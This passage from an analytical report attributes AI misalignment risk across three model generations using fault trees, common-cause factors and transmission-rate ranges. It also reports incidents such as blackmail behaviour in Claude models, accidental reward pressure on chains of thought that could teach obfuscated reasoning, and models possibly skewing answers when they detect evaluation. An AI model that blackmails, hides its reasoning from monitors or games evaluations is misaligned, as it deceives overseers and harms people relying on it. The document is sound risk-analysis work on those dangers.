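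The model also treats the two risks as independent, and both sides of the debate give reasons to doubt that. Shlegeris's escaped AIs could push developers into building something worse, so preventing an escape might also lower the later risk. Another participant suggested that controllable AIs of intermediate ability could produce convincing evidence of the dangers of racing to superintelligence, which might make people more cautious. A project that halved the early risk would need to lower the later risk by only 0.06 points for this indirect benefit to exceed its direct one. Preventing early scheming could also raise the later risk, if the scheming would have scared people into stopping.

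## Shared causes, unknown transmission rates and missing paths

The two-phase model treated the early and later risks as independent, and the fault tree for A, B and C treats its six events the same way. If some of those events share a cause, an analyst can do the arithmetic correctly and still assign the risk to the wrong generation. The same can happen if the transmission rates are wrong, or if the tree leaves out one of the ways C could become misaligned.

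Nuclear engineers have long had to deal with all three problems. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009, revised 2017) covers probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) of power plants. When there is no agreed way to model something, such as a shared cause, analysts check how much the result changes under other assumptions. They calculate with a range of values for uncertain numbers. If they know that something is missing, they add it or show that even a pessimistic estimate of it would make little difference.

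### One flaw behind two faults

In a common-cause failure, a single fault disables several components that the analyst assumed were independent. For example, the same software error disabled both of Ariane 5's guidance units.

The simplest way to allow for this is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from a cause that disables all the components at once, and that the rest are independent. If each of two components fails with probability *Q*, then

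P(both fail) = β*Q* + [(1 − β)*Q*]²

Suppose each of two pumps fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in a million attempts. If β is 0.1, both fail about once in 10,000 attempts, or a hundred times as often.

The same model can link the training of B and C. Suppose the company's training objective has a 10% chance of being flawed, and a flawed objective misaligns both models. Each still has a 10% chance of fresh misalignment, but now they always have it together, so β is 1. C is misaligned whenever the objective is flawed. If the objective is sound, C is misaligned only when A's fault passes through both links, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1. C's total chance of misalignment is 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.1) = 0.19, and the risk of catastrophe is 9.5%.

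The table gives the but-for shares. The middle row gives them for the case where half of the fresh misalignment in B and C comes from the shared flaw.

| β for fresh misalignment in B and C | Total risk | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 11.3% | 35.8% | 15.9% | 38.1% |
| 0.5 | 10.4% | 40.8% | 9.1% | 33.0% |
| 1 (one shared flaw) | 9.5% | 47.4% | 0% | 26.3% |

B's share has disappeared even though no single event has become more or less likely. Whenever B's training goes wrong, C's does too, so repairing only B's training prevents nothing. C's share falls because B can still have the same flaw and pass it on after the company has repaired C's training. A's share rises partly because the other two faults now coincide, so there are fewer histories in which they would have caused the catastrophe without A.

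The total risk falls, whereas it rose for the pumps. The pumps cause trouble only if they fail together, but a single fault is enough to misalign C, so the more often two faults coincide, the fewer histories contain at least one fault.

Shared causes are more dangerous when a catastrophe requires several safeguards to fail. Suppose each successor always picks up its predecessor's fault unless a test catches it, and the company uses the same test at both links. The test has a 50% chance of catching every fault and a 50% chance of catching none. Each transmission rate is still 0.5, but either both transmissions can happen or neither can. The risk rises from 11.3% to 15.4%, and A's share to 52.8%.

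An analyst can look for a common cause by asking whether learning about one event would change the estimate of another. If the company found a flawed objective in B's training, for example, it would expect the same fault in C. The analyst can correct for this by giving the flaw its own place in the tree. A's fault and the flawed objective then each get 47.4% under the but-for test, and their Shapley values are equal. Without that change, B would get zero, and a reader might conclude that nobody needs to examine B's training, even though B is the first model in which the company could discover the flaw.

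Checking every pair of events gets harder as a tree grows, since five inputs make 10 pairs and ten make 45. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts that dealt mainly with catastrophic misuse and partly with loss of control. Most current models of AI risk assume that inputs are independent, which Jackson and colleagues think is rarely justified. For example, a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. But estimating each dependence adds numbers that can be so uncertain that they defeat the purpose. Jackson and colleagues take this as an argument for small models.

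The tree for A, B and C has six events and therefore 15 pairs. An analyst could start with the pairs that a single repair would fix.

### Common causes among real models

Models in the same line can share a base model, data and a developer's methods. If B and C start from the same pre-trained base, anything that went wrong in its pre-training can affect both. The shared base also makes subliminal learning more likely, so it can raise the transmission rates.

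Shared data may explain the blackmail behaviour seen in Claude models. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it believes this behaviour came from pre-training and that later training didn't suppress it enough. If several models learned it from the same text, an investigator who traced it from each model to its predecessor would miss the cause.

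A developer's methods can also affect several models at once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of Mythos's chains of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before it answers, to the system that calculated its rewards. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, Mythos's immediate predecessor. Developers read chains of thought for signs of bad intentions, but a model rewarded for them may learn to write reasoning that merely looks good, so one mistake could weaken this check on several generations.

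Anthropic's own risk estimate may also have a common cause of error. The company separately assesses how likely Mythos is to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt is to succeed despite the safeguards. Both assessments rely partly on tests of how well the model can act covertly. If those tests underestimated this ability, both assessments would be too optimistic, and treating them as independent would understate the risk.

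A shared cause can be hard to tell from transmission. OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, the company traced the habit to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality, which scored answers containing those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited. OpenAI applied the reward only to that personality, but the habit spread beyond it. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, GPT-5.5 started training before anyone had found the cause, and staff noticed the habit as soon as they began testing the model in the company's coding tool.

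GPT-5.5 might have learned the habit from the same reward, or from training data that contained earlier models' answers. In the first case, the earlier model is in B's position in the example and has no share, while in the second it passed the habit on. OpenAI sensibly removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but doing both wouldn't show which route mattered. A developer who needed to know could train two small models, each exposed to only one of the routes.

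Analysts can also assume too many shared causes. Nuclear engineers look for groups of components with the same purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment, and the NRC warns that uncertainty about how to model these groups can lead analysts to overestimate common-cause failure. Two models from the same company may have little in common if the company changed its data and methods between them. Setting β to 1 would then wrongly remove B's share.

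### Reporting a range of transmission rates

The transmission experiments can't rule out a rate as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9. The table shows how the but-for shares change when the rate is the same at both links and the other probabilities keep their original, independent values.

| Rate at each link | Total risk | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.6% | 2.9% | 7.7% | 87.9% |
| 0.3 | 7.8% | 18.7% | 15.2% | 60.0% |
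| 0.5 | 11.3% | 35.8% | 15.9% | 38.1% |
| 0.7 | 16.1% | 49.3% | 14.1% | 23.4% |
| 0.9 | 22.2% | 59.2% | 11.7% | 13.9% |

If the rate is *t*, removing A's fault lowers the risk by 16.2*t*² percentage points. Raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.9 makes this reduction 81 times as large.

The ranking of the generations also changes with the rate. A's share overtakes B's at 0.25 and C's at about 0.51. At 0.5, C is narrowly ahead of A, so a tiny increase in the rate, which nobody has measured, would make A look more important than C.

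An analyst should state the assumed transmission rates and report the resulting range for A's share. In the example, A's share is 35.8% if both rates are 0.5, and ranges from 2.9% to 59.2% if both lie between 0.1 and 0.9. As in the simulations, the analyst should vary the two rates together to allow for what the NRC calls a state-of-knowledge correlation.

Spending decisions can depend less on the transmission rate than the shares do. In the earlier choice between four ten-million-dollar measures, suppose the screening always stops a fifth of the faults that B would otherwise pass to C. Screening is then the best choice if the rate is above about 0.43, improving the emergency controls is best between about 0.38 and 0.43, and improving C's training is best below about 0.38. The company can therefore choose screening without knowing whether the rate is 0.6 or 0.9, although A's share would be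 very different at those two rates.

Without direct measurements, the range has to come from experts. Jackson and colleagues think subject specialists give the most valid estimates, but these specialists are scarce. Good general forecasters might substitute for them on some questions, but nobody knows whether this works for new and highly technical ones. Experts of any kind struggle without data to calibrate their judgements, and there is very little data on transmission between frontier models.

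Language models are a cheaper source of estimates. Jackson and colleagues cite a study that found the models biased towards well-represented contexts and inconsistent with one another. Jackson and colleagues also worry that more capable models might recognise when they are being evaluated and skew their answers. In a tree about inherited misalignment, an estimator from the same line as the models being assessed would be another common cause.

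They think expert judgement is increasingly used partly to compensate for tests that don't measure what risk models need. The experiment with a harmless implanted trait would help here.

### Risk that the tree gives to no one

The tree counts poor research by B as fresh misalignment in C only if C's 10% chance includes it. If the 10% covers only accidents in C's own training, the tree doesn't attribute the risk from B's poor research to any model.

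The Shapley values add up to 100% even if the fault tree is missing a path, because they divide only the risk that the tree contains. AECL's fault tree for the Therac-25 left out programming errors, and no one could have detected the omission from the remaining figures.

Suppose B's poor research has a separate 5% chance of misaligning C. The total risk is then 13.2%. B's own fault and its research together account for 28.2% of it, up from B's 15.9% in the original tree. A's share falls from 35.8% to 29.1%, and C's from 38.1% to 30.9%.

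An analyst who can't estimate the probability of the missing path can still work out how high it would have to be to change the conclusion. B's combined share overtakes A's when that probability exceeds about 5.3%, and overtakes C's at about 5.8%. Anyone who thinks poor research could misalign C more than 6% of the time therefore can't leave the path out.

A missing path matters less to the ranking if it is unrelated to any of the generations. For example, if an outside attacker had an independent 5% chance of corrupting C's training data, the reduction in risk from removing any one generation's fault would be a twentieth smaller, so the ranking would stay the same.

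Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current risk estimates may be lower bounds, because they cover only a few of the possible scenarios. They say lower bounds can help people compare safety measures but are less suitable for deciding whether a system is safe enough. That is reasonable for the total risk, but a stage's share of it can rise or fall when the analyst adds a path. Comparisons of safety measures can also mislead if including the missing path would have revealed a better measure, such as checking B's research.

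This method works only for paths that somebody has thought of. For the others, the NRC relies on precautions such as safety margins. An incident that no cut set in the tree can explain would reveal a missing path.

### Testing a model of something that hasn't happened

Analysts normally test a risk model by comparing its predictions with events. That isn't possible for an AI catastrophe that has never happened, and the purpose of the model is to help prevent one. Jackson and colleagues suggest several weaker tests:

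- **Stability.** The analyst varies the estimates and checks whether the order of importance stays the same. The worked example fails, because A and C change places at a rate of 0.51. A tree with a missing path could pass easily, though, so stability is no evidence of completeness.
- **Partial validation.** Researchers test one part of the model with an experiment. The implanted-trait experiment would do this for a transmission rate.
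- **Tracked assumptions.** The analyst records the evidence for each assumption, and revises the model when that evidence changes instead of waiting for a fixed date. In the example, a new way of training C should prompt a revision.

They also expect analysts to need several models, since there is no consensus on whether fault trees, Bayesian networks or something else best suits each kind of AI risk. They would be more confident in a result if models built on different assumptions agreed on it. They would also count it as a good sign if the models ranked safety measures in the same order while disagreeing about the size of the risk. But agreement is much weaker evidence if all the models use the same experts or leave out the same path.

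### A checklist for reviewing an attribution

1. What harm, moment and baseline did the analyst choose, and does the conclusion depend on them?
2. Which account of causation produced the shares, and should they add up to 100%?
3. Could one flaw in a base model, dataset, test or training method cause several events in the tree? If so, give it its own event and recalculate.
4. What transmission rates did the analyst use, and where did they come from? Recalculate with both rates at a stated low and high value, and see whether the order changes.
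5. Which paths to the harm are missing, and how likely would each have to be to change the decision?
6. Who estimated the probabilities? If a language model did, could it have the fault under investigation?
7. Does the recommended safety measure remain the best choice after these changes?
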